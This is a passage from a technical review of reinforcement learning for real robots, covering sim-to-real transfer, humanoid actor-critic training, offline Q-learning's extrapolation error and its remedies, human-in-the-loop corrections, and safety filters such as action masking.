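Domain randomisation lets engineers train a policy without relying on one accurate simulator. They choose a range of values for each property they cannot measure well, such as friction, mass, lighting or camera angle. The training program repeatedly draws new values from these ranges and runs the policy under each combination. It stores all the resulting transitions in one replay buffer and trains a single Q-function on them.

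If an image does not show how slippery a cube is, the same image can come from simulators in which different actions are best. The robot can tell how slippery the cube is only from what happened earlier in the attempt, so the Q-function has to take that history into account to identify the right action.

Suppose that 20% of the simulated cubes slip out of every quick grasp, while lowering the gripper first always works. A failed grasp no longer ends the attempt. A greedy policy that considers only the current image must make the same choice every time:

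- Always grasping quickly is worth 0.8, because the slippery cubes never leave the table.
- Always lowering the gripper first is worth 0.9.
- Grasping quickly, and lowering the gripper only after a slip, is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.96.

The third policy needs memory because the best action changes after a slip, while the image may look exactly the same. Before the first grasp, the quick grasp is worth 0.96 and lowering the gripper is worth 0.9. After a slip, the quick grasp drops to 0.81, below the unchanged 0.9 for lowering the gripper. Designers can provide information about earlier attempts by adding recent images and actions to the input, or by using a network with memory.

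Actor-critic methods can partly avoid averaging Q-values over different levels of friction. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program that can give the critic information from the simulator that the actor does not receive. If that information includes the friction, the critic can learn a separate value for each level. This works because the robot runs only the actor. A policy that maximises Q directly has to evaluate its Q-function on the robot, where nobody knows the exact friction.

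The number of randomised simulators used in training also matters. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) compares two SAC policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, one trained in 128 randomised simulators and the other in 8,192. The first looked good in simulation but was less stable and earned much less reward on the real robot. This fits the simulation optimisation bias described by Muratore and colleagues, which shrinks as the number of simulators grows.

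QT-Opt policies trained in simulation with only the scene's appearance randomised performed much worse on real robots. James and colleagues trained three policies, each with a different strength of variation in textures, colours, lighting and backgrounds. All three grasped an object in 98% of simulated attempts, but on real arms they succeeded in only 37%, 35% and 33%, with the lowest rate for the policy trained with the strongest randomisation. Heavy randomisation had disrupted DDPG training in earlier work, but QT-Opt trained stably with it.

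### Translating the images

James and colleagues got better results by using the random images to train a separate translator. Their method, RCAN (randomised-to-canonical adaptation networks), converts every image into one standard, or canonical, simulated style. It works as follows:

1. The program pauses a simulated grasping attempt and gives the scene random textures and lighting. It also shifts the arm and tray slightly. It saves the resulting image.
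2. It saves a second image of the same scene in the canonical style, with plain colours for the background, tray and arm, and a fixed light. The objects keep their random textures.
3. A generator network learns to turn the first image into the second. A further network learns to tell its output from genuine canonical images, which pushes the generator towards sharper pictures.
4. QT-Opt trains in the simulator with both the original image and the generator's version as input.
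5. On the robot, the generator translates each camera image before the Q-function scores any actions.

The generator never trains on real photographs and processes a real image as one more random variation of the scene. Without any real data, RCAN raised the success rate on unfamiliar objects to 70%, about twice the rate with randomisation alone. James and colleagues suggest that handling the visual complexity in a separate network helps by making the Q-function's task easier.

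RCAN's translated images contained small errors, particularly around the gripper. QT-Opt normally reopens the gripper and tries again after a miss, but with RCAN it rarely did, probably because the network could not distinguish a small object from a flaw in the image. The retries returned after training on 5,000 real grasps.

Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *RL-CycleGAN*, translate in the opposite direction, making simulated images look real during training. The robot can then use its camera images directly, without losing time to translation. They built on CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched collections of simulated and real images. One generator makes simulated images look real and another makes real images look simulated. Applying both in turn should return the original image.

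That requirement does not stop the generators from changing the task. A cube can vanish in the first translation and reappear in the second if the first generator hides enough information in the picture. Rao and colleagues therefore trained Q-functions alongside the generators and penalised any change in the Q-value. For an original image, its translation and its translation back, the penalty is

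(q − q′)² + (q − q″)² + (q′ − q″)²

where each q is the Q-value of the same action for one of the three images. Suppose closing the gripper has a value of 0.8 in the original, 0.1 in the translation with the missing cube, and 0.8 again after the return. Then the penalty is 0.49 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.98. If only the colour of the table changes, the three values should stay the same and the penalty should be close to zero. A designer does not have to specify which objects matter.

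The penalty compares the value of one action at a time, so it misses any change that leaves that value the same. It also disappears if the Q-functions assign the same value to everything, and Rao and colleagues warn that training can collapse this way if the parts of the objective have the wrong weights.

The first tests of the translators used grasping policies trained only in simulation. With plain CycleGAN, 61% of grasps on real arms succeeded, and adding the Q-value penalty raised this to 70%. Each figure comes from 408 grasps, 102 on each of four robots, so the difference is about 2.7 standard errors if the grasps are independent. RCAN also reached 70%, but it used no real data, while these translators had learned from images of 580,000 real grasping attempts.

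The next table compares success rates on the same type of arm for different numbers of real attempts. "Current policy" means the robot gathered the real data with the policy being trained. "Recorded" means the data came from scripts and older policies.

| Training method | Real data | None | 5,000 | 28,000 | 580,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | Current policy | 21% | 30% | – | – |
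| Randomised simulator | Current policy | 33–37% | 77–85% | 92% | – |
| RCAN | Current policy | 70% | 91% | 94% | – |
| No simulator | Recorded | – | 15% | 16% | 87% |
| RL-CycleGAN | Recorded | – | 75% | 86% | 94% |

A small amount of real data helps far more when combined with a good simulator. A policy trained only on 5,000 recorded attempts usually failed, but one trained with RL-CycleGAN, which used the same recordings to train both the translator and the policy, succeeded 75% of the time. Data collected with the current policy seem to help even more, probably because they include that policy's own mistakes. James and colleagues collected 5,000 grasps this way in a day, and most of the improvement came from the first 2,000.

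Without real data, RCAN leads ordinary randomisation by at least 33 percentage points. After 28,000 real grasps, it leads by only two points, which could be due to chance. Randomisation may therefore be enough for a team with a few weeks of robot time, although it was a poor substitute for real data.

Rao and colleagues repeated their test on a second robot, which picked trash-like items out of three bins. With 80,000 recorded attempts, mixing in unmodified simulated images gave 36% successful grasps, and RL-CycleGAN gave 95%. This result makes it less likely that the method works with only one arm or one simulator. But both translators correct only what the robot sees. If the real objects are heavier or more slippery than the simulated ones, even a perfect image will lead to the wrong Q-values.

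### Humanoid robots trained with a critic

The most prominent recent trials use actor-critic methods on humanoid robots. *FastTD3* describes what its developers believe to be the first documented case of a policy trained with off-policy reinforcement learning controlling a full-size humanoid outside a simulator. The robot was a Booster T1, and the policy controlled 12 joints while the arms, waist and head stayed fixed. The method is ordinary TD3, trained with many simulators in parallel and 32,768 transitions in each update.

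In the same work, Seo and colleagues trained a second simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, with a reward function that earlier developers had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural walk, but FastTD3 learned a gait with abrupt arm movements that made it unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait but made PPO walk too slowly. The total reward therefore does not reliably show whether a policy is fit for a robot, and a reward function that works with one algorithm may need changes for another.

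In a follow-up, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole-body control. They trained walking policies for all the joints of the G1 and T1 in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They randomised mass, friction, joint control settings and action delay, and pushed the simulated robots every few seconds. Their reward had fewer than ten terms, while comparable systems often use more than 20. A real G1 running policies trained with FastSAC, a similarly accelerated version of SAC, completed a dance lasting over two minutes and lifted a box.

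Some of their settings are relevant to the errors described in earlier sections. Averaging the values from two critics worked better than taking the smaller one, which is what clipped double Q-learning does, although FastTD3 had generally done better with the smaller value. The difference may come from layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale and was used only in the later version. A discount factor of 0.97 was best for walking and 0.99 for the longer dance.

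Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, trained a larger network with far fewer updates. They made only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, so errors in the critic had fewer chances to compound. They also limited the size of the network's weights and internal signals. They report that training a walking policy for a real G1 took only minutes, compared with hours for PPO.

All these humanoids ran only the actor, so the critic's errors affected them only indirectly. The Baxter arm, the Turtlebot and the QT-Opt arms ran the Q-function and chose the action with the highest Q-value. The humanoid trials are therefore good evidence that Q-functions can help train policies for complicated robots, but they do not test greedy action selection on hardware.

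### The case for PPO

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) calls PPO the de facto approach for policies that go straight from a simulator to a robot, and reports that policies trained with PPO and domain randomisation transferred reliably to a physical robot. The researchers chose PPO because it is accessible, and they expect similar results from other methods that can use many simulators at once, including SAC.

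*Physical AI* recommends on-policy learning in fast simulators, where PPO's need for fresh data matters little, and off-policy learning where data come from real robots. Developers also use PPO for convenience. Seo and colleagues note that popular robot-training software often supports only PPO, and developers have spent years tuning rewards and simulators around it.

The recent results weaken this case mainly for complicated robots. Kim and colleagues found that FlashSAC and PPO performed about equally on simpler tasks, like walking on four legs or using a two-fingered gripper. FlashSAC was much better on humanoids and many-fingered hands, where PPO needs a lot of fresh data to cover the possible movements. In the 15-minute study, PPO struggled when the robot was pushed hard every one to three seconds, while FastSAC and FastTD3 learned quickly.

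Shorter training matters because engineers rarely succeed on the first attempt. They test a policy on the robot, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again. Ten rounds of training take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each, or 30 hours at three hours each.

However, the developers of the new methods ran these comparisons themselves, and mostly measured reward and training time in simulation. Seo and colleagues don't report how often the real robots fell or completed a run, either with their own policies or with PPO. Off-policy actor-critic methods are now a credible alternative for training humanoids quickly, but nobody has yet shown that the resulting policies are more reliable on hardware than PPO's. Engineers who have a fast simulator for a four-legged robot have little reason to give up PPO.

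### How much a few trials can establish

A single successful run shows that a policy can work on a real robot, but gives little information about how often it will fail. A humanoid that fell once every 20 minutes on average would still complete a two-minute dance about nine times out of ten, so a video of one successful dance does not show that the robot is reliable enough to leave unattended.

Trials are more informative when they report the numbers of attempts and successes, though many are small. A policy with a true success rate of only 86% would still succeed in all 20 attempts, as on the Baxter arm, about 5% of the time. With 408 grasps, a measured success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95% with 80% probability would take about 430 attempts with each policy.

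These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, a robot often grasps the same five or six objects repeatedly under the same lighting, so 102 grasps provide less information than 102 independent ones would. Testing on more objects, in more rooms and with more robots would reduce the uncertainty more than repeating the same attempts.

Testing one trained network more times also does not show how much the outcome depends on chance in training. The two Turtlebot runs used the same method and ended at 80% and 100%. Karttunen and colleagues saw larger differences in simulation when they retrained all the layers of three DQNs that differed only in their original training run. The average success rates were 59%, 100% and 54%.

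Small trials are much better at finding the cause of a large failure than at measuring a precise success rate. Zhang and colleagues traced the Baxter's failure to its camera images by replacing them and keeping everything else the same, which restored the robot's performance. A similar comparison in 20-attempt tests of their modular network gave a median error of 41.8 cm in one condition and 4.6 cm in the other.

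## Trials of Q-functions trained on real robot data

A Q-function can also learn from data recorded on the robot itself. This avoids the mismatches described in the previous section, because the images, friction and delays in the data are real. But the recordings cover only the actions somebody tried, while the Q-function gives a value to every possible action. The recordings provide no way to check the values of untried actions, and the resulting extrapolation error is a central problem in learning from recorded data.

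### Values for actions the robot never tried

Suppose a robot arm has a cube between its fingers. In the recorded data, closing the gripper succeeded 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8. The data contains no examples of the gripper twisting sharply as it closes. Twisting would knock the cube away nine times out of ten, so its true value is 0.1. If the network estimates that value at 0.95, a greedy policy will twist the gripper instead of just closing it.

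Overestimating an action's value does more harm here than underestimating it, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the network badly overestimates 2% of the untried actions, independently of one another, a search over 64 random candidates will include at least one of them 73% of the time.

Backups then spread the overestimate to earlier decisions. Suppose the cube is two moves away and γ = 0.9. Approaching from above is really worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65, and approaching from the side is worth 0.70. Backups that use the overestimate of 0.95 raise the estimate for approaching from above to 0.77, so the arm approaches from above, twists, and earns 0.08 on average. Its first mistake comes two moves before the untried action, on a movement that the recordings cover well.

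If a robot kept learning while it worked, it would try an overvalued action, fail and lower its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed data set, so it provides no such correction. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the error in each Q-value includes the error in the next one multiplied by the discount factor γ, so errors accumulate from backup to backup. Extrapolation error comes from gaps in the data that more recordings of the same kind do not fill, whereas overestimation bias can arise from noise even when the data cover every action.

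### QT-Opt, the 2018 grasping trial

QT-Opt is still the main example of a policy that maximises Q directly on hardware. Its training data came from 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robot arms. A script that succeeded 15–30% of the time collected the first data, and the learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50%. The policy chooses each movement by using Q to score 64 candidates in each of two rounds.

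The backup uses clipped double Q-learning with two older copies of the network, called target networks. The first is a running average of recent weights, and the second lags about 6,000 updates behind it. If a* is the best next action according to the first copy, the target uses the smaller of the two copies' values for it:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a*), Q₂(s′, a*)]

If the copies output values of 0.95 and 0.60 for the twist, the backup uses 0.60. Taking the lower value helps only where the copies disagree, and they can share the same mistake. QT-Opt's network also cannot output a value above 1, so errors cannot grow without limit, but an untried action can still outrank one worth 0.8.

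On the real arms, with recorded data only, using the smaller of two Q-value estimates raised the success rate from 63% to 81%. It made little difference in simulation, where 60 simulated robots kept collecting new data. Kalashnikov and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps when the data comes from other policies. That fits the extrapolation error explanation, although differences between the simulator and the real robots could also have affected the results.

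In the main test, each arm made 102 attempts to grasp objects that were not in the training data, for a total of 714. The policy trained only on the recordings succeeded in 87% of attempts. The researchers then continued training while the arms made 28,000 more grasps, using policy weights updated every ten minutes. They gradually raised the share of new data in training from 1% to 50%, and the success rate rose to 96%. An earlier system, which predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed, reached 78% after training on 900,000 grasps.

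The QT-Opt policy also learned movements that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. In one test, the researchers pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. QT-Opt still grasped the ball in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier system.

The policy was less reliable when it had to empty a bin of 28 objects. Over five trials of 30 attempts each, it succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts and 76% of all 30, and it emptied the bin twice. Many failures involved small objects in corners that the arm could not reach because of its movement limits.

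In dense clutter, the arm sometimes repeatedly let go and regrasped. This often produced a successful grasp eventually, but it wasted time. Kalashnikov and colleagues do not identify the cause. Delay is unlikely, because the arm stopped before each decision. Extrapolation error is plausible, since the training bins never held more than ten objects. In a fuller bin, the network's value estimates for lifting an object and for letting go to try again may be too inaccurate to rank the two actions consistently.

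### What the last 28,000 grasps may have corrected

Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the fresh grasps worked as "hard negative mining", in which the policy tried actions whose values were too high, the actions failed, and training lowered those values. Their comparison of data sets is consistent with this. Adding 260,000 recorded grasps to an initial 320,000 raised success from 78% to 87%. Adding 28,000 fresh grasps raised it another nine points, so on average each fresh grasp raised success about as much as nine recorded ones.

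A simulated experiment shows how much the variety of actions in the training data matters. The data came from a script and a mediocre QT-Opt policy, each of which succeeded in about 30% of attempts. Training on 300,000 steps from the script gave a 20% success rate, and the same number from the policy gave 37%. Training on 150,000 steps from each gave 86%. The script tended to move down early in an attempt and up later, so its data contained few examples of other movements at those stages.

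Neither result isolates over-optimism. The final policy had also trained for longer, on more recent data from the arms that would be tested, and the new grasps included successes as well as failures. A direct test would start four copies of the 87% policy and give each the same number of further updates, with different additional data:

- no new grasps;
- 28,000 new grasps by an older policy on the same arms in the same weeks;
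- 28,000 grasps by the current policy;
- 28,000 grasps by the current policy, with the failures it had rated above 0.8 replaced by its other grasps.

If the suggestion is right, the third copy should clearly do best, and the fourth should lose most of the benefit. The experimenters should also compare predicted and measured success before and after the extra training. Predictions should start too high mainly for movements rare in the recordings, and fall most for those movements. As in the original trial, 714 grasps per copy would be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points.

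### Remedies and their costs

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training error:

α [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ]

The sum is over all actions, a_data is the recorded action, and α sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the values are 0.95 for the twist, 0.8 for closing the gripper and 0.5 for opening it, and the recorded action is closing. The penalty pushes down hardest on the untried action with the highest value, so it lowers the twist with a strength of 0.40 and opening with 0.26, while it raises closing with 0.66.

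CQL does not distinguish bad untried actions from good ones, so the robot can miss some improvements it could have found. Its values also tend to be too low, which can make the policy worse when the robot starts practising. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time but CQL values it at 0.3. If the robot then tries a worse action and learns that its value is 0.5, that action will have the higher Q-value and the robot will switch to it.

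Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) limits this by ceasing to push a value down once it falls below the return of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If the reference policy succeeds 60% of the time, the better action keeps a value of about 0.6 and the robot continues to use it. The designer has to estimate the reference policy's return, and the data must still be varied enough.

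*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) compared CQL and Cal-QL in simulation. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's success rate fell from 70% to 5% over 300,000 steps of practice, while Cal-QL's rose from 71% to 93%. On a kitchen task with only 19 demonstrations, all successful, Cal-QL reached 23%, while a policy that imitated the demonstrations reached 69%.

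Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about untried actions at all. Its backup uses a state value, V(s′), that it learns only from recorded actions. Let u be the amount by which the Q-value of a recorded action exceeds V(s). IQL minimises

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average over the recorded actions. A higher τ moves V towards the best of them. If 30% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, V is 0.30 at τ = 0.5 and 0.79 at τ = 0.9.

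IQL can combine good steps from different recordings, but it does not use actions that appear in none of them. Its Q-function may still overrate untried actions, because training does nothing to lower their values. A robot that maximised this Q-function over all possible movements could therefore choose an overrated action. To avoid this, IQL trains a separate policy to imitate the recorded actions with above-average values.

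*ROVE* (2026) applies the same asymmetric error to a humanoid robot, but learns only state values, not a Q-function. Over three rounds of practice and human correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Without a Q-function to average over chance outcomes, a high τ can overestimate a state's value when some attempts succeed by luck. If one action succeeds 30% of the time by chance, τ = 0.9 again gives a value of 0.79.

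HIL-SERL is an actor-critic system that relies on a human operator. When the robot is about to fail, the operator takes over, and the program adds the correction to the training data. These corrections supply good actions in the states where the policy goes wrong, but they take a lot of human attention. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the operator controlled the robot for 47% of HIL-SERL's training steps on average.

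The operator's corrections may also be poor. *ROVE* reports that people who took over a humanoid often hesitated or pulled the hand back while they adjusted to the robot's posture. A policy that imitated these corrections did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

### Credit for attempts that a human rescued

Human corrections can cause a critic to overvalue bad actions, even when the operator is skilled. Suppose the robot drags a block away from its slot at step 50, the operator takes over at step 60, and the block goes in at step 100. With γ = 0.98, backups can give the bad move a value of about 0.36 because success followed 50 steps later, although its value might have been zero without the operator.

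Liu and colleagues try to remove this undeserved credit with a method called PACT, which works as follows:

1. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1.
2. In each rescued attempt, the program looks for a stretch before the takeover in which estimated progress fell.
3. At the takeover, it compares the critic's values for the policy's action and the operator's action.
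4. If the policy's action has the higher value, the program subtracts the difference from the backup targets in that stretch, with most of the reduction near its end.
5. It also trains the actor directly towards the operator's action and away from its own.

They compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real six-jointed arm. The last two columns show the critic's average error in the stretches where progress fell, measured against the return that followed:

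| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success | HIL-SERL critic error | PACT critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick out a banana | 67% | 95% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | 55% | 70% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

Average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, and the operator's share of the training steps fell to 32%. But the PACT critic's values were further from the measured return in four of the five tasks, so its advantage seems to come from ranking bad moves lower rather than from predicting the return more accurately. The measured return includes the operator's rescue, so it probably overstates what the robot would have achieved alone. PACT's lower values may be closer to that figure.

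On the insertion task, the full method reached 90% after 30 minutes. It reached 60% without the critic's correction and 80% without the actor's extra training. This is useful evidence that optimistic values cause trouble on real robots, but correcting the critic accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Practice in rounds with RL-100

The highest success rates in these recent trials come from *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), which improves a policy with PPO's objective instead of maximising Q. The policy starts by imitating demonstrations, and the objective limits how far each update can change it. *RL-100* applies this objective to recorded attempts as well as live ones. This approach keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the main alternative to penalising Q-values.

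RL-100 alternates between practising and training on the growing set of recordings, and finishes with a short period of live learning. Lei and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring, bowling and folding boxes. Averaged over the tasks, success developed as follows:

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation from camera images | 45.3% |
| Imitation from 3D point clouds | 67.8% |
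| After rounds of training on recorded practice | 91.8% |
| After live learning | 100% |

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, but this total combines eight tasks and two versions of the policy. Most of the figures for individual tasks come from 50 attempts, so a task with no failures could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test the faster version on removing an orange from the juicer, because that version was sensitive to noise and the task required a grasp in a tight, slippery space.

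Each task took about 115 demonstrations and 1,000 practice attempts, or roughly 14 hours. The largest average gain came from the rounds of recorded practice, which included the policy's own failures. This is consistent with the QT-Opt result, but neither study measured how much an equal amount of data from another policy would have helped.

Lei and colleagues argue that the published HIL-SERL trials were easier because they used shorter tasks and often restricted how the wrist could turn. The two systems have not been tested on the same set of tasks, so their success rates do not show which method is better.

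### Q-values from an imitation policy

An imitation policy also contains information about which actions are good. Dodeja and colleagues turn it into Q-values with a method called Q2RL. They assume that demonstrators choose better actions more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with value. The Q-function then follows from the policy's action probabilities:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + α H(s)

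V(s) is the policy's average return from state s, which the researchers estimate from trial runs. π(a|s) is the probability of action a, and H(s) is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Suppose V is 5, α is 1, and the policy pushes a peg in 70% of the time, tilts it 20% of the time and backs away 10% of the time. The Q-values for these actions are then 5.45, 4.19 and 3.50, respectively. An action that demonstrators never took gets a very low value, so this starting point does not favour untried actions.

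The assumption can fail when a preference is only a habit. If a demonstrator takes one of two equally good routes nine times out of ten, the formula assigns that route a value 2.2 higher than the other's.

As the robot then practises, the imitation policy proposes one action and a SAC actor proposes another. A frozen copy of the extracted Q-function scores the first, and a copy that continues to learn scores the second. The robot carries out the action with the higher score. After training, it often used the imitation policy to grasp a pipe and line it up, and the actor to push it into place.

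Dodeja and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, with 20 trials per method on each of three tasks. After at most two and a half hours of practice, its success rate at inserting a peg reached 100%, 1.4 times that of the imitation policy. Its success rate was 3.75 times as high as the imitation policy's for assembling a pipe and twice as high for collecting two parts from rearranged bins.

The baseline, IBRL, also chooses between imitated and learned actions, but scores both with one Q-function that starts from random values. It matched Q2RL on the peg task when the replay buffer contained the demonstrations, and failed every trial without them. On the other two tasks, it failed every trial even with them. The researchers tested the best saved version of each method, which tends to overstate the performance of both.

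During training on the peg task, IBRL twice pressed so hard that the robot shut down with a fault, while Q2RL caused no such faults. Two faults are too few to measure a difference in risk. Q2RL also trained its actor to stay close to the imitation policy, which may explain its gentler movements. In simulation, choosing between actions with two Q-functions was essential, but starting the learning copy from the extracted values had little effect on success.

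### Ranking proposals with Q-planning

In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) leave the imitation policy unchanged and train only a Q-function to rank its proposals. For each decision, the policy proposes 32 or 64 sequences of 32 actions. The Q-function scores each sequence, and the robot starts to carry out an average of the sequences, weighted in proportion to exp(Q/λ). After every round of practice, the researchers update the Q-function on both successes and failures.

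The backup uses the sequence the robot carried out next in the recording, so training never needs the value of an untried sequence. Letting the planner choose the next sequence in the backup brought no improvement. Treating 32 actions as one decision gives errors fewer chances to build up, because a 320-step task needs ten backups in a row instead of 320. If each backup added 0.01 of error to the values, the total error without discounting would be 0.1 instead of 3.2.

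On a real two-armed robot, they started from 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 20 practice attempts per task. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure but did not take over. The baseline retrained the imitation policy on its successful attempts:

| Task | Imitation alone | With Q-function, before practice | With Q-function, after practice | Imitation retrained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
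| Stack cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card into a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%. The leads of 35 and 50 points over the retrained policy are still unlikely to be due to chance.

If the real robot used the published settings, part of the first gain, from 40% to 65%, could come from averaging the proposals rather than from the Q-function. With Q-values between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, no proposal can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. Even if half of them scored 1 and the other half 0, the better half would receive only 73% of the weight. The robot would therefore carry out something close to a plain average of the proposals, and averaging may steady its movements by itself. The later rise to 90% is better evidence for the Q-function, because only the Q-function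 changed between rounds.

### Why proposals suit a Q-function

Ranking actions proposed by an imitation policy is easier for a Q-function than scoring every possible movement. The proposed actions are usually similar to those in the recordings, where the Q-values are most reliable, and the Q-function only needs to put a few dozen plausible options in roughly the right order.

Giridhar and colleagues compared ways of generating the candidates on ten simulated tasks, with 20 attempts each. The imitation policy alone succeeded in 90% of attempts. Success was 89.5% with candidates made by adding independent random noise to each of the policy's actions, and 93% with smoother noise or the policy's own proposals. The researchers explain that independent noise produced jagged candidates that lay outside the training data and received falsely high Q-values. This explanation matches the theory, but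 the gap between 89.5% and 93% is only seven attempts out of 200.

Choosing greedily among the proposals did not completely remove the problem. After practice in simulation, always taking the highest-scoring proposal reached 95%, while taking the weighted average reached 99%. A single overrated proposal can decide a greedy choice but has only a small effect on an average. Averaging can fail when good proposals differ widely. For example, averaging a reach toward the left object with a reach toward the right one produces a reach into the gap between them.

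Training only the Q-function and leaving the imitation policy frozen also takes less compute, because the Q-function has about a billion parameters and the imitation policy has several billion. The Q-function can learn from failed attempts, which an imitation policy should not copy. Because the imitation policy is frozen, a bad update to the Q-function cannot destroy the skills the robot started with.

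The robot can only use behaviour that the imitation policy proposes. If a suitable sequence has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, it appears at least once in 64 draws 47% of the time. At 0.1%, this falls to 6%. Q2RL can go beyond the imitation policy's proposals because its actor proposes its own actions, but the Q-function must then score actions that may be unlike any in the data.

A Q-function's values can also be unreliable for familiar actions when the state is unfamiliar. If a cup has rolled to a position that appears in none of the recordings, the Q-function has to extrapolate the value of every proposed action, even an ordinary movement.

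## Safety limits on actions and their effect on learned values

Good training data make a dangerous action less likely but cannot rule it out, because a robot will eventually reach a state the data do not cover. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter can stop a collision that the Q-function failed to predict. It also changes what happens after the policy chooses an action, so Q-values learned without the filter may be wrong once it is running.

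### Fixed limits on speed, force and workspace

The simplest filter caps the robot's speed, force and range of movement, whatever the policy requests. It needs reliable readings of the robot's position and effort, but no model of the task. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, used such caps on a robot hand with 16 joints. Each decision could move a joint's target by at most 0.09 radians, and the target had to stay within 0.3 radians of the joint's measured angle. They found that limiting the size of each movement was essential to keep the hand from moving too fast.

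A speed limit also determines where the other limits must be set. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 45 cm to stop. At half the speed it needs about 16 cm. A workspace boundary protects a wall only if the gap between them is at least the robot's stopping distance.

A fixed speed limit low enough for a crowded aisle makes a robot needlessly slow in an empty hall, and a speed limit can't stop a robot hand from dropping a glass by opening slowly. If the robot trains with the limits in place, the Q-function learns their effect. If an engineer then lowers the speed limit, some Q-values become wrong, because the action that the network learned as "fast" now moves the robot slowly.

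### Masking forbidden actions

A mask forbids particular actions in particular states. A rule checks each available action, and the greedy policy chooses only among those that pass:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over a in S(s)

S(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s. Masking suits a policy with a few discrete actions, and a policy that searches for an action, like QT-Opt, could check each of its 64 candidates against S(s). Either way, it must be possible to tell whether an action breaks the rule before the robot takes it. This is easy for a rule against steering towards a wall less than a metre away, but hard for a rule against spilling coffee.

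Masking only at the moment of choice can lead the robot into places where it no longer has a good option. Suppose a warehouse robot can enter an aisle or take a detour worth 0.6. In the aisle, driving fast is worth 1.0 and driving slowly is worth 0.4, but a rule forbids driving fast there. With γ = 0.9, the two kinds of backup give these results:

| Backup | Value of entering | Value of detour | Choice | Discounted reward |
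|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.60 | Enter | 0.36 |
| With the mask | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.60 | Detour | 0.60 |

If the backup omits the mask, more practice does not help. The robot enters the aisle, drives slowly and earns little reward, but the next backup still uses the estimated value of driving fast. The mask blocks fast driving, so the robot never gets the experience that could correct that estimate.

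The remedy is to apply the same mask inside the backup:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], with the maximum over a′ in S(s′)

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) proposes masking unsafe actions in the Q-learning update and gives an example where masking them only after training produces a worse policy. One path leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state, and a safe branch off that path leads to a reward of 1. A separate safe path leads to a reward of 2. Ordinary Q-learning learns to head for the 3, so a mask added after training diverts the agent to the branch worth 1. With the mask in the update, the agent learns to take the path worth 2.

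Kalweit and colleagues also compared masked backups with an infinite penalty for entering an unsafe state. Masked backups needed 25% fewer samples when the task had one tempting unsafe branch and up to 90% fewer when it had ten. The mask excludes an unsafe branch from the start, whereas a penalty works only after the program has tried the branch. These were small tasks with a lookup table. They then used the method in a DQN that chose lane changes, and trained it in a traffic simulator and on recorded motorway traffic.

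The aisle robot's mistake is a case of delusional bias, because its backups use the value of an action that no permitted policy can take. Lu and colleagues note that constraints on the policy can cause this bias even when the program does not approximate the value function, so the aisle robot could still overvalue the aisle if it stored every value in a table.

Actor-critic methods can have the same problem if a filter alters the actor's output on the robot but not in the backup. The critic then scores an action that the robot will never carry out. Passing the next action through the filter before the critic scores it can prevent this.

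### Limits on total risk

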